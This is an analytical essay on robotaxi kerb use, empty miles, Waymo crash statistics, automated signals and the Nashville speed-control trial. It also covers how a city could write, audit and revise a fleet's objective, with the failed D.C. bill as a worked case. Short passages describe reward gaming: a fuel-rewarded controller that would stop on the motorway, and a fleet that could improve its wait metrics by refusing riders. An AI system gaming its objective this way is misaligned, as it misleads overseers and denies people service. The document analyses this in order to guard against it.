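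*The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from an interview with Michael Hyland, one of the researchers, that the fleet drove 564,650 kilometres a day with the ban. That was about 60 per cent more than when the cars could wait at the kerb, or 8.3 kilometres per trip instead of about 5.2. Most of the extra distance came from circling. When demand dipped and a car had nowhere to stop, the software gave it short "fake" trips around the area where it predicted the next request.

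A narrower ban did much less harm. Autofleet, which supplied the simulator, reports that keeping cars away from residential kerbs and metered spaces raised empty travel by 5.4 per cent. A city could therefore protect its most contested kerbs without greatly increasing empty travel.

Waymo approached the researchers with the idea and helped design the experiments. Hyland told Hubbard that the researchers made the final choices and did not rerun anything at the company's request. He also said Waymo supplied no data, which contradicts Autofleet. Hyland was closer to the work, and he named INRIX and Replica as the sources of the parking and trip data. He conceded that the direction of the result was obvious beforehand and that only its size was in doubt.

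The choice of baseline is a bigger problem than the funding. In Streetsblog SF's *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (2026), Chris Kucera, a local transport advocate, objects that robotaxis in San Francisco may already wait in any legal parking space. The 60 per cent is the effect of a ban the city does not have, so it can't be the benefit of giving Waymo reserved spaces. Kucera would charge for the kerb instead, arguing that a modest fee would probably still cost the company less than driving around empty.

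The study measured distance, waiting times, the share of requests matched and how productively the cars used the kerb, but it did not model congestion. Fleisher infers from the kerb results that a space used by robotaxis could bring local businesses eight to ten times as many potential customer visits as a space for private cars. But kerb turnover is a poor proxy for customers. A robotaxi often parks outside a shop only because that was the nearest gap, and its next passenger may be several streets away.

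### Forecasts for New York

New York has no commercial Waymo service, so the argument there depends on forecasts. A July 2026 report from Hunter College's transport research programme and the campaign group Open Plans compared California's robotaxis with New York's Ubers and Lyfts. Kuntzman (2026), in *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic*, gives its main figures:

| | Empty miles per passenger mile | Total miles per passenger mile |
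|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in California | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| Uber, Lyft and similar in New York | 0.49 | 1.49 |

A robotaxi that replaced an Uber and behaved as it does in California would drive 45 per cent more empty miles than the Uber and 14.8 per cent more miles overall. If 2,000 robotaxis were introduced without replacing any other vehicles, they would add 293,800 miles a day to the city's streets, or about 147 each.

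Limited parking could make the difference larger. In California the cars spend about 58 per cent of their empty time parked, which suggests that they circle less than their critics assume. If they could park for only 25 per cent of that time in New York, they would drive another 62,000 miles a day by the report's estimate.

Waymo objects that California is the wrong guide, because cars in a denser city don't have to go as far to find the next passenger. This is probably true of the drive to the pickup, and the 0.49 for New York's existing fleet is consistent with it. The argument is weaker for parking, which is scarcest where demand is densest. The company also told Kuntzman that its empty share is falling and that it would never replace the city's whole for-hire fleet. Replacing only part of the fleet would limit the total effect without changing the effect of each car.

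### What crashes per mile can settle

Waymo makes its strongest claims about safety. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) reports the company's September 2026 announcement that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles and reports an even wider gap for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

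The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently reached a similar conclusion. WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026) describes the result, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the crash rates.

| Crashes counted | Robotaxis, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
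| Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Reported crashes, IIHS | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| All collisions in CPUC reports, late 2025 | About 11 | No comparison |

The last row converts Robotaxi Tracker's figure of 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips, using the average trip length in Abdelhalim's data. This rate is much higher, presumably because it includes minor bumps and collisions where another car hit a stationary Waymo. None of the three rates is wrong, but they can't be compared.

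Together the first two are good evidence that a Waymo is much less likely than an average human driver to be in a serious crash on a given mile. They are weaker evidence about deaths, because US drivers have only slightly more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, even 271 million miles would produce only about three. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* argues that robotaxis should be compared with professional drivers, who crash less often than average motorists. If professionals had half the average injury rate, Waymo's rate would be 64 per cent lower than theirs, compared with 82 per cent lower than the average.

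A rate per mile also counts an empty mile the same as one with a passenger. People who drive themselves to work have no empty miles, but robotaxis in California have driven nearly 1.9 miles for every mile with a passenger. If their crash rate is the same with and without a passenger, the reduction in injury crashes per mile with a passenger is about 66 per cent. David Zipper, a transport writer quoted by Smith, says the empty miles seem to "counteract the safety claims". This is an overstatement for people who would otherwise have driven, because the fleet would have to drive more than five times as far as they would have to cause as many injuries. The claim is stronger for people who would otherwise have taken a train. A low crash rate also does not offset the congestion that empty miles add.

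### Stopped cars and closed freeways

A car stopped in a junction is very unlikely to injure anyone, but it can hold up other traffic. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. That evening the cars sent so many requests at once that replies were delayed, and some cars waited at junctions until a reply came.

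Waymo (2026) disclosed in a filing to the CPUC that the 829 cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or at least 53 hours in total. Waymo cautioned that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Emergency workers had to move two cars by hand. The company suspended its service just before 6 p.m. and has since added alerts for a surge in requests and a way to tell its cars about a blackout.

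The crash rate would have been just as low if the cars had blocked the streets all night. A more useful measure would be how long each stopped car delayed other road users, especially fire engines and ambulances. Waymo first claimed the December figures were confidential, then released them voluntarily, but reserved the right to keep similar data secret in its quarterly reports.

The dispute over freeways is about dangerous driving that had not yet led to a crash. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, California's DMV barred the company from every freeway in the state, calling its freeway driving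 an "imminent hazard".

Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. That can be true alongside the DMV's statement, because the DMV was judging the chance that the next car would hit a worker. A car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds miles but no crashes to the statistics, so it slightly lowers the crash rate. The DMV could also consider earlier incidents. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, but these had not stopped the problem.

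An overall average also could not have shown that freeways were safe, because Waymo only opened them to passengers in 2025 and most of its 271 million miles were presumably on city streets. Aguilar Prieto (2026) notes in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that freeways were open in five of the company's 13 operating areas when it suspended freeway driving nationwide. The California ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the fault, and its cars continue to use ordinary streets in the meantime. Some passengers will take slower routes and others will go back to human drivers, but the DMV had no published crash rate for freeway work zones to weigh against these drawbacks.

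### Signals that retime themselves

Engineers have been more open about the objectives of automated signals. SCOOT, a British system in use since the 1980s, makes small, frequent changes to green times to reduce a weighted sum of vehicle delay and stops. SCATS, from Sydney, is designed to keep the approaches to a junction about equally full. Both rely mainly on vehicle detectors, and pedestrians usually register their presence by pressing a button.

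Google's Green Light estimates traffic patterns from Google Maps and suggests new signal timings, which a city's engineers can accept or reject. Its main aim is to reduce stop-and-go traffic. When Google presented the project in 2023, it was active at 70 junctions in 12 cities. Google said early results showed potential for up to 30 per cent fewer stops and 10 per cent lower emissions at junctions. The "up to" figures are best cases, and the emissions figure came from a model of how vehicles burn fuel, not from air measurements.

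Stops are a sensible proxy for fuel use, because a car burns a lot of fuel getting back up to speed, but they are a poor proxy for lost time. If 100 drivers each stop for ten seconds, they lose 1,000 seconds. If new timings stop only 40 of them, but for a minute each, the number of stops falls by 60 per cent but the time lost rises to 2,400 seconds. Google's two headline figures also leave out pedestrians, who may wait longer if an engineer lengthens the main road's green to avoid stops. City staff approve each change, so they can check the crossing times first, but they have to remember to do it.

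### A hundred cars near Nashville

Software can also smooth traffic by controlling cars within it. On a busy motorway, one driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and the disturbance travels backwards until cars far behind come to a halt for no visible reason. A car that leaves a larger gap and holds a steady speed can absorb part of the disturbance.

In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, whose leaders included Alexandre Bayen, tested the idea with 100 cars in the morning rush on Interstate 24 near Nashville. A person steered each car while software controlled its speed, in some cases with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The reward was mainly for fuel saved by both the controlled car and the cars behind it, so that the policy could not save fuel in one by making the others burn more. Before the trial, the researchers also had to limit how far the gap ahead could grow,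 because a car rewarded only for saving fuel does best by stopping on the motorway, as the simulated car did on the ramp.

Roadside cameras tracked traffic along about four miles of the motorway. The researchers estimated from the cars' movements that vehicles near the controlled cars used roughly 15 to 20 per cent less fuel than the rest. This is encouraging evidence from a real road, but it is weaker than a comparison of whole mornings with and without the software, because cars close behind a controlled car may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as their lane or their position in a traffic wave.

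The fuel estimate also leaves out journey times, including those of drivers who joined upstream of the cameras or were stuck on a slip road. Steadier motorway traffic could well have helped them too. But a larger gap could have led cars to move in from the next lane, slowing the drivers behind, and fuel saved per car does not measure that delay.

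## Setting, checking and revising an objective for a shared network

The Nashville researchers limited the gap in front of each car because a controller rewarded only for saving fuel would have stopped on the motorway. A city that licenses a robotaxi fleet has to foresee the same kind of behaviour in thousands of cars. It usually has to prevent it through permit terms, because it doesn't write the company's software.

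A bill in Washington, D.C., proposed such terms. The *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (D.C. Council, 2026), which councilmember Charles Allen introduced in May, would have allowed driverless taxis in return for a tax on every mile, a cap on fleet size, and plans to reduce empty driving and serve all eight of the city's wards. *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reports that a council committee voted the bill down on 12 November, but it is still a useful real case to compare with an invented one.

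### Writing the objective down

Suppose a city with three districts licenses 3,000 robotaxis, and 5,400 people request rides in the evening peak hour. The city wants quick journeys, little empty driving, reasonable waits for a ride in every district, short waits for pedestrians crossing the road and a clear path for ambulances.

Five goals are about as many as a city can manage. Transportation for America's *Centering priorities*, a guide from an advocacy group, recommends three to five, with one to three measures for each. It warns that many agencies adopt four measures that all count congestion: the reliability of travel times, delay, freight delay and miles of congested highway lane. The city would make the same mistake if it added average speed and vehicle delay to a formula that already included travel time. It therefore uses a single measure of time:

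cost = total person travel time + (price × empty miles)

The fleet must minimise this cost without breaching three floors:

- The average wait for a car is at most 10 minutes in every district.
- The average wait to cross the road is at most 30 seconds at every signal on the fleet's main routes.
- A fleet car gets out of an emergency vehicle's way within 30 seconds.

Travel time includes riders' waits, their rides and the time other people lose because of the fleet. The city counts each empty mile as equivalent to 1.5 minutes of travel time, to reflect noise, crash risk and wear on the road. This figure excludes the delay an empty car causes, because travel time already includes it. If the city could measure only riders' time, it would need a higher figure to account for the time other people lose.

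The company can't meet the pedestrian floor by itself, because the city controls the signals. If pedestrians have ten seconds in each cycle to start crossing, keeping their average wait to 30 seconds requires a signal cycle of no more than about 78 seconds. With ten seconds lost in each cycle, the shorter cycle gives about 5 per cent less green time per hour than a 120-second cycle would. The city therefore has to work out how many fleet cars the street can take at the shorter cycle, and give the company that number as its limit.

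No company can promise that its cars will never block a fire engine, so the emergency floor also has to specify what happens after a failure. The D.C. bill asked companies for a plan explaining how emergency workers could contact them, tow a car and tell whether it was driving itself. A second plan had to cover network failures and power cuts, like the one that left Waymo's cars standing at dark junctions in San Francisco. These plans are useful, but a company with a good plan can still block a fire engine, so the time limit is needed to measure whether the plan worked.

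### How a floor changes the plan

The main decision in the peak hour is how many idle cars to send to the outer district, where few people request rides. The table compares three plans, on the assumption that each empty mile delays other people by a total of half a minute. It leaves out time on board, which is the same in all three.

| | No floor | 10-minute floor | 6-minute floor |
|---|---|---|---|
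| Average wait in the centre (4,000 riders) | 3 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Average wait in the inner suburbs (1,000 riders) | 5 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Average wait in the outer district (400 riders) | 16 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Empty miles | 9,000 | 9,800 | 12,400 |
| Waits plus delay to others | 27,900 minutes | 27,600 minutes | 31,400 minutes |
| Cost, with empty miles priced | 41,400 | 42,300 | 50,000 |

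Without a floor, the company picks the first plan because it has the lowest cost. The 10-minute floor rules that plan out. Riders in the outer district then save six minutes each, while riders in the centre wait 18 seconds longer. The total cost rises by 900 minutes, or ten seconds for each of the 5,400 riders.

Tightening the floor to six minutes adds much more to the overall total. It saves the 400 outer riders another four minutes each, or 1,600 minutes altogether, but raises the overall total by 7,700 minutes. A council that saw only the outer district's wait might vote for six minutes, so its staff should show it the whole table.

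### Weights, floors and ranked priorities

The city could get the same result without a floor by counting each minute of waiting in the outer district as 1.4 minutes, which would make the second plan score best. But that weight works only for this level of demand. If only 200 people in the outer district requested rides, instead of 400, and nothing else changed, the weight would have to be more than 2.75 to produce the same plan. A 10-minute floor would protect riders there equally well at either level of demand.

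The protection a floor provides can become wasteful. Suppose four people in the outer district request rides between 3 and 4 a.m., and the fleet has to drive 60 empty miles to keep cars near them. At two minutes a mile, including the delay to others, that driving takes 120 minutes. If each person saves ten minutes, the total saving is only 40. A weight would let the fleet stop keeping cars there at that point, but a floor would still require them, so the city has to decide which hours the floor covers.

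Every floor also implies a weight, even if no one calculates it. Choosing the 6-minute plan over the 10-minute one makes sense only if a minute in the outer district is worth nearly six minutes elsewhere. Some councillors might defend that ratio, but they should know what it is before they vote.

Ranked priorities are stricter still, because the city never gives up any of a higher goal to gain more of a lower one. Few goals deserve that treatment in normal service. If the top goal is to minimize the longest district wait, for example, the fleet must choose the 6-minute plan, even if it were to cost ten times as much.

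A ranking is more useful when the fleet can't meet every floor. Suppose a crash closes the bridge to the outer district, and the only other route passes a hospital's ambulance entrance. If emergency access ranks above taxi waiting times, the company lets waits exceed ten minutes and records why. Without a ranking, the software's designers make that choice, perhaps unknowingly.

A sensible objective therefore uses all three methods: weights for ordinary trade-offs, floors for people who would lose out if only the total counted, and a ranking for days when the floors conflict.

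### What Washington asked for

The D.C. bill had the parts of such an objective but didn't combine them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comment on the Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* quotes the bill as requiring a company to plan to "minimize the operation of an autonomous vehicle without a passenger". The company also had to "fairly rebalance fleet vehicles to reduce disparate availability or wait times". Rebalancing means driving empty cars to places that lack them. In the invented city, the no-floor plan does better on the first duty and the 10-minute plan on the second, so a company could have defended either plan.

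The Sierra Club's *DC Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Needs Stronger Protections for Transit, Traffic Congestion* (2026) objected that the bill neither defined nor quantified "minimize", which left no way to measure compliance. The city could largely solve this by setting a maximum acceptable wait, because "minimize" would then mean driving the fewest empty miles that keep waits within that limit.

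The bill's tax of 15 cents a mile was more precise. It applied whether or not the car had a passenger. An average Waymo trip in California involves about 6.1 miles of driving, 2.8 of them empty, so the tax would come to about 92 cents, including 42 cents for the empty miles. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that summarised the July hearing, reports that business and community groups wanted a fee per trip instead. A fee of 92 cents a trip would raise the same amount, but a company would pay no less if it cut its empty driving.

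Even the tax per mile would have changed dispatch only slightly. The company moves the idle car described earlier six miles to the city centre if the chance of a request there is above 36 per cent, and a tax of 15 cents a mile raises that threshold to 42 per cent. The threshold would be higher if the company used the invented city's formula, which values an empty mile at two minutes, including the delay to others. At 30 cents a minute, that adds 60 cents to the 50 cents a mile the company spends on driving, for a total of $1.10. The six-mile move would then cost $6.60, and the 18-minute wait it might prevent is worth $5.40, so the threshold would be 6.60 ÷ (6.60 + 5.40), or 55 per cent.

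*DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes the revised bill that Allen published shortly before the vote. The revised bill halved the tax to 7.5 cents, which lowers the threshold to 39 per cent. It cut the fixed charges far more, from a million dollars to $15,000 for an application and from $5 million per permit to $750 per vehicle. Cutting the fixed charges more was reasonable, because a fixed charge can keep a company out of the city but has no effect on where its cars go once the company has paid.

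The Institute for Progress' *Testimony on Washington DC's Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act* recommended applying the tax to human-driven ride-hailing too. That would be consistent, since an Uber without passengers takes up as much road as an empty Waymo.

The cap on fleet size was cruder. The original limit was 200 cars per company until 2028, after which a company with a city-approved plan could ask for more. The revised version kept 200 per company, added a citywide limit of 800 and required new legislation to raise either. A cap limits total traffic, but it can increase the empty miles per trip, because cars in a small fleet spread across eight wards have to drive farther to reach each passenger. The Institute for Progress wanted a cap of at least 600 and published, outcome-based thresholds for exceeding it. In the invented city, that might mean allowing another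 500 cars after the fleet has met every floor for six months, which would give the company equally strong incentives to meet the floors and to fake meeting them.

### What floors do not solve

Laidlaw and colleagues make the most general objection, that adding constraints to a learning system "simply shifts the difficulty" from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and their weights. They are right that somebody still has to choose the 10-minute limit, and that a list of floors omits whatever nobody thought of. But residents can argue about a 10-minute wait more easily than about a weight of 1.4.

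A district can also meet a floor based on average wait even if some of its riders wait much longer. If 300 riders in the outer district wait 7 minutes and 100 wait 19, the average is 10 minutes and the district passes. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Data, Tools, and Metrics for Equity in Decisions* (2025) raises a similar concern about maps of disadvantaged areas, which can overlook people just outside a cut-off or in places that seem well off overall. One federal tool set its cut-off at the 65th percentile of a combined index, while another used the 90th percentile for individual burdens together with a test of income or education. A better rule for the fleet would require that nine in ten riders wait no more than 15 minutes. The outer district would fail it, because only three-quarters of its riders do.

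A company can also game several measures at once. Suppose the app tells those 100 riders that no cars are available. The district's average wait falls from 10 minutes to 7, total waiting falls by 1,900 minutes and empty miles fall too. Every measure in the objective improves because 100 people get no ride. Adding more measures of waiting would not help, since those would improve too. The city needs to count the requests that the app refused, and preferably also the people who opened it, saw a 19-minute wait and gave up. It should also watch fares, because a high enough price would drive the same riders away.

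The weights are political choices, and they can affect people they don't appear to concern. If the city weighted an empty mile at less than 0.375 minutes instead of 1.5, the 10-minute plan would score better than the first plan even without a floor. Waiting times in the outer district would then depend on a weight that officials chose to reflect noise and road wear. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, say that for many systems the choice of what to optimise "amounts to a political decision". Transportation for America makes the same point about scoring road projects, where an agency that gives 50 points to congestion and 25 to safety has declared that safety matters half as much.

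None of this is a good reason to avoid numerical objectives. A dispatcher has to trade empty miles against waiting times anyway, and if the city doesn't decide how to weigh them, the company will.

### Checking the result

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish performance metrics, which are part of a system's reward, from oversight metrics, which people monitor but the system does not optimize. The invented city could use several measures only for oversight, such as bus speeds on the fleet's main routes, refused requests and the number of pedestrians who cross against the signal.

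A held-back measure has to cover something the main measures don't. Melbourne's surveyors checked arrival times, which the contract also rewarded, so they missed the skipped stations. A measure also stops being held back once the company's income depends on it, so the city should use it to open an investigation rather than to set a fine. This is also fairer to the company, which could reasonably object to a penalty under a standard it had never seen.

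Someone other than the company should collect at least some of the data. The fire department already records when its engines leave and arrive. The city can also send test riders, who request cars at random times and places and note how long they wait. If cars collect 90 of 100 test riders within the limit, the true share is probably between 84 and 96 per cent. That is precise enough to expose a company that reports 99 per cent. The test riders need ordinary accounts, or the software might learn to recognise them.

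The company will still have to supply most of the detail, and the cars can record plenty of it. The D.C. bill would have required a log of potholes with their exact coordinates and times, and a car that can record those can also record where it drove empty.

Most of the checking has to happen after a fleet starts work, because testing before launch shows less than it seems to. The original bill required 250,000 miles of testing in the District, and the revised one requires 75,000 driverless miles. In Waymo's analysis, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a company would have a three in four chance of driving 75,000 miles without one. The bill's standard for refusing a permit is that a fleet is more dangerous than an average driver, but a considerably more dangerous fleet could still complete the test without an injury crash.

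To find out what a new dispatch rule does, the city can require the company to switch it off on some days, as Minnesota did with its ramp meters and Google with its altered routes. The switch has to cover the whole city, because a district that used the new rule alone might improve by drawing cars from the others. If the outer district's average wait typically varies by two minutes from day to day, the city needs about 32 weekdays with the rule and 32 without, or 13 weeks in total, to detect a change of one minute. Like Google's test, this one won't detect slower changes, such as people selling their cars.

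### Limits on sudden change

A city could get a warning that its fleet's behaviour has changed by using a method from Laidlaw and colleagues, who tested a penalty for unusual behaviour on a simulated ramp. They couldn't calculate exactly how far a new policy had moved from the old one, so they trained a second neural network to tell the two apart and estimated the distance from its outputs. The city would give a similar classifier records of where the cars went in a month it was happy with and in the current month. If the classifier can easily tell the two months apart, the city should find out why.

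The choice of distance affects which changes set off the alarm. Suppose stopping in bus lanes becomes 50 times more common. The chi-squared distance scores each stop by that ratio minus one, or 49, while the more widely used KL divergence scores it by the logarithm of the ratio, or about 4. A city worried about rare and serious behaviour should prefer the chi-squared distance and accept more false alarms from events such as snowstorms and football finals.

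The choice of accepted month matters even more. If the city had used Waymo's first month in the California data, when nearly two-thirds of its miles were empty, later improvements would have set off the alarm.

### A log of changes

Gilbert and colleagues propose that whoever runs a learning system keep a public document called a Reward Report. It records what the system optimises and why, the oversight metrics, known failures, how people can contest a decision, when the next review is due and what would trigger an earlier one. The most important part is a log of every change and the reason for it, whereas other documentation usually describes a model at only one moment.

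Their traffic example is invented. In it, Caltrans uses automated cars to smooth traffic near an exit from a freeway in Oakland. With speeds in metres per second, the reward is:

reward = 25 − |25 − average speed| − 0.1 × (total shortfall in following gaps below one second)

An automated car following half a second behind the one in front loses 0.05 points, the same as if average speed moved 0.05 metres per second further from the target. The formula is simple enough to publish, and it has no terms for lorries or side streets. The log records what happened after the system went live in January 2021.

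| Date | What officials learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | The system performed worse than in simulation | Lengthened the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres and retrained the system |
| 1 April | It was holding up diesel vehicles near the exit | Began to measure diesel traffic |
| 15 May | Diesel traffic at the exit had fallen significantly | Nothing |
| 12 June | Residents of nearby Emeryville complained of diesel vehicles, noise and fumes | Set up a taskforce to report within two regular meetings |

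The officials did much of what the proposal recommends. They met every six weeks, found the problem and added an oversight metric for it. The metric fell a month before the emergency meeting, but nobody had decided in advance how large a fall would require action. Under the rules, Caltrans and the two cities had to agree on what counted as "significant". A fall in diesel traffic at a congested exit could also look like an improvement if nobody checked where the vehicles had gone.

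The regular meetings included Caltrans, Oakland and Berkeley but not Emeryville, so the town that received the diverted traffic could raise the matter only by complaining. Its residents waited about ten weeks after the first warning for an emergency meeting, and would wait up to another twelve for a recommendation.

The log helped officials trace the complaints to the system's treatment of diesel vehicles. But the case is invented, so it can't show that real agencies would keep such a log honestly or read it. It is more useful as a warning that a measure needs a threshold, a person who must respond when the figure crosses it, and a role for the neighbours in decisions.

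### How often to revise

In the Oakland example, the agencies also retrain the system every six weeks, but the trial described above takes 13 weeks. If the dispatch rule changes before the trial ends, the city can't tell which version caused the result.

Frequent changes to the objective cause other problems. A company considering a depot to serve the outer district needs to know that the floor will last long enough to justify building it. Residents can no longer compare one year with the next. An agency under pressure may also be tempted to replace a measure just as its results start to look bad, and a fixed timetable for revisions makes that harder to disguise. Revising too slowly is no better, as when drivers in Minnesota queued for 20 minutes under a formula that did not account for them.

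The parts of an objective don't all need the same timetable. One reasonable arrangement for the invented city would be:

| Part | Regular review | Reason to review early |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | When the permit expires, after three years | Immediate danger to the public |
| Price of an empty mile | Every year | Total empty miles rise by more than a fifth |
| Floors | Every three years | The fleet misses one for two quarters in a row |
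| List of measures | Every three years | A held-back measure crosses its threshold |

The three-year permit comes from the D.C. bill, whose revised version would also have let the transport department stop a dangerous fleet immediately. When the city replaces a measure, it should keep publishing the old one alongside the new one for about a year. Transportation for America adds that an agency should explain publicly why it made a change, because people are more likely to trust a process when the agency admits it needed improving.

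The city also has to decide what happens if it misses a review. Under the revised D.C. bill, the city would have automatically approved an application if its transport department missed the deadline. The Foundation for American Innovation had argued for something similar, pointing out that the department had already ignored legal deadlines. Automatic approval is a fair response to delay, but it would be risky for a safety review, because an overworked office could approve a fleet without reading its report.

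### Who may decide

Many cities don't have the authority to set any of these terms. In California, two state agencies hold that authority, and local officials have been asking for more of it. Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, reports that San Diego transport officials repeated that request in November, after the state's freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station.

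Minnesota's cities have started to write their own rules. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) describes an ordinance, due for a final vote on 1 October, that would require a human monitor in every driverless taxi. The mayor had criticised it and could veto it. A monitor in every car would remove much of the saving from doing without a driver, so the rule might determine whether Minneapolis has a fleet before anyone discusses how to run one. St Paul's council president proposed that the planning commission study driverless taxis before suggesting rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protections, according to MPR News' *St. Paul council members join Minneapolis in push for regulating driverless rideshare* (2026). This approach is slower but leaves more room to choose an objective.

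Congress could overrule state and local governments. In February a House panel voted 12–11 to advance the SELF DRIVE Act, which would limit their regulatory authority, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo and others had pushed for it. Another bill, which passed its House committee 62–2 in May, would create federal rules for automated commercial vehicles that cross state lines. Holland & Knight wrote in June that it remained unclear whether Congress would agree on anything broader.

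ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that a third federal bill would set national standards to keep automated vehicles from impeding emergency operations. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that its sponsor, Kevin Mullin, was responding to cars that had delayed emergency crews and driven through construction zones.

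National rules make sense for emergencies. Fire crews need to move a stalled car the same way in every city, and it is impractical for a company to program its cars to recognise a different procedure in each one. The case is much weaker for national limits on waits and empty miles. A ten-minute limit on waits may be generous in a dense city but impossible to meet in a rural county, and the people who live with the result can judge it best.

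Local control also has a weakness, because cars cross boundaries. If the invented city charged 60 cents for each empty mile, the company could send idle cars to circle in the next town. The city's figures would improve, but its neighbour would be in Emeryville's position. A state or regional body could prevent this by setting common definitions, data formats and a minimum price, while each city chose its own floors. The state would also have to give cities the raw data they need to measure and enforce those floors.

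Whoever decides should have to hear from the people affected. The National Academies list legitimacy, meaning a fair and unbiased process, as one of three qualities of a useful indicator, along with technical credibility and relevance to the decision. The D.C. bill was weak on legitimacy because it exempted the transport department from holding a public hearing or inviting comments before deciding on a permit. Residents of a poorly served ward would have had to rely on the department to notice the problem.

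The council did hear from the public on the bill itself, at a ten-hour hearing with more than 80 witnesses. Labour unions and ride-hailing drivers opposed it, and Holland & Knight report concerns about safety and about the District's roughly 35,000 gig workers. *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes jobs and public safety as the main issues when the bill failed. The invented city's formula counts minutes and miles, so putting thousands of drivers out of work would not change a fleet's score. The committee in Washington was still deciding whether to have a fleet, while the formula can help a city decide how to run one.
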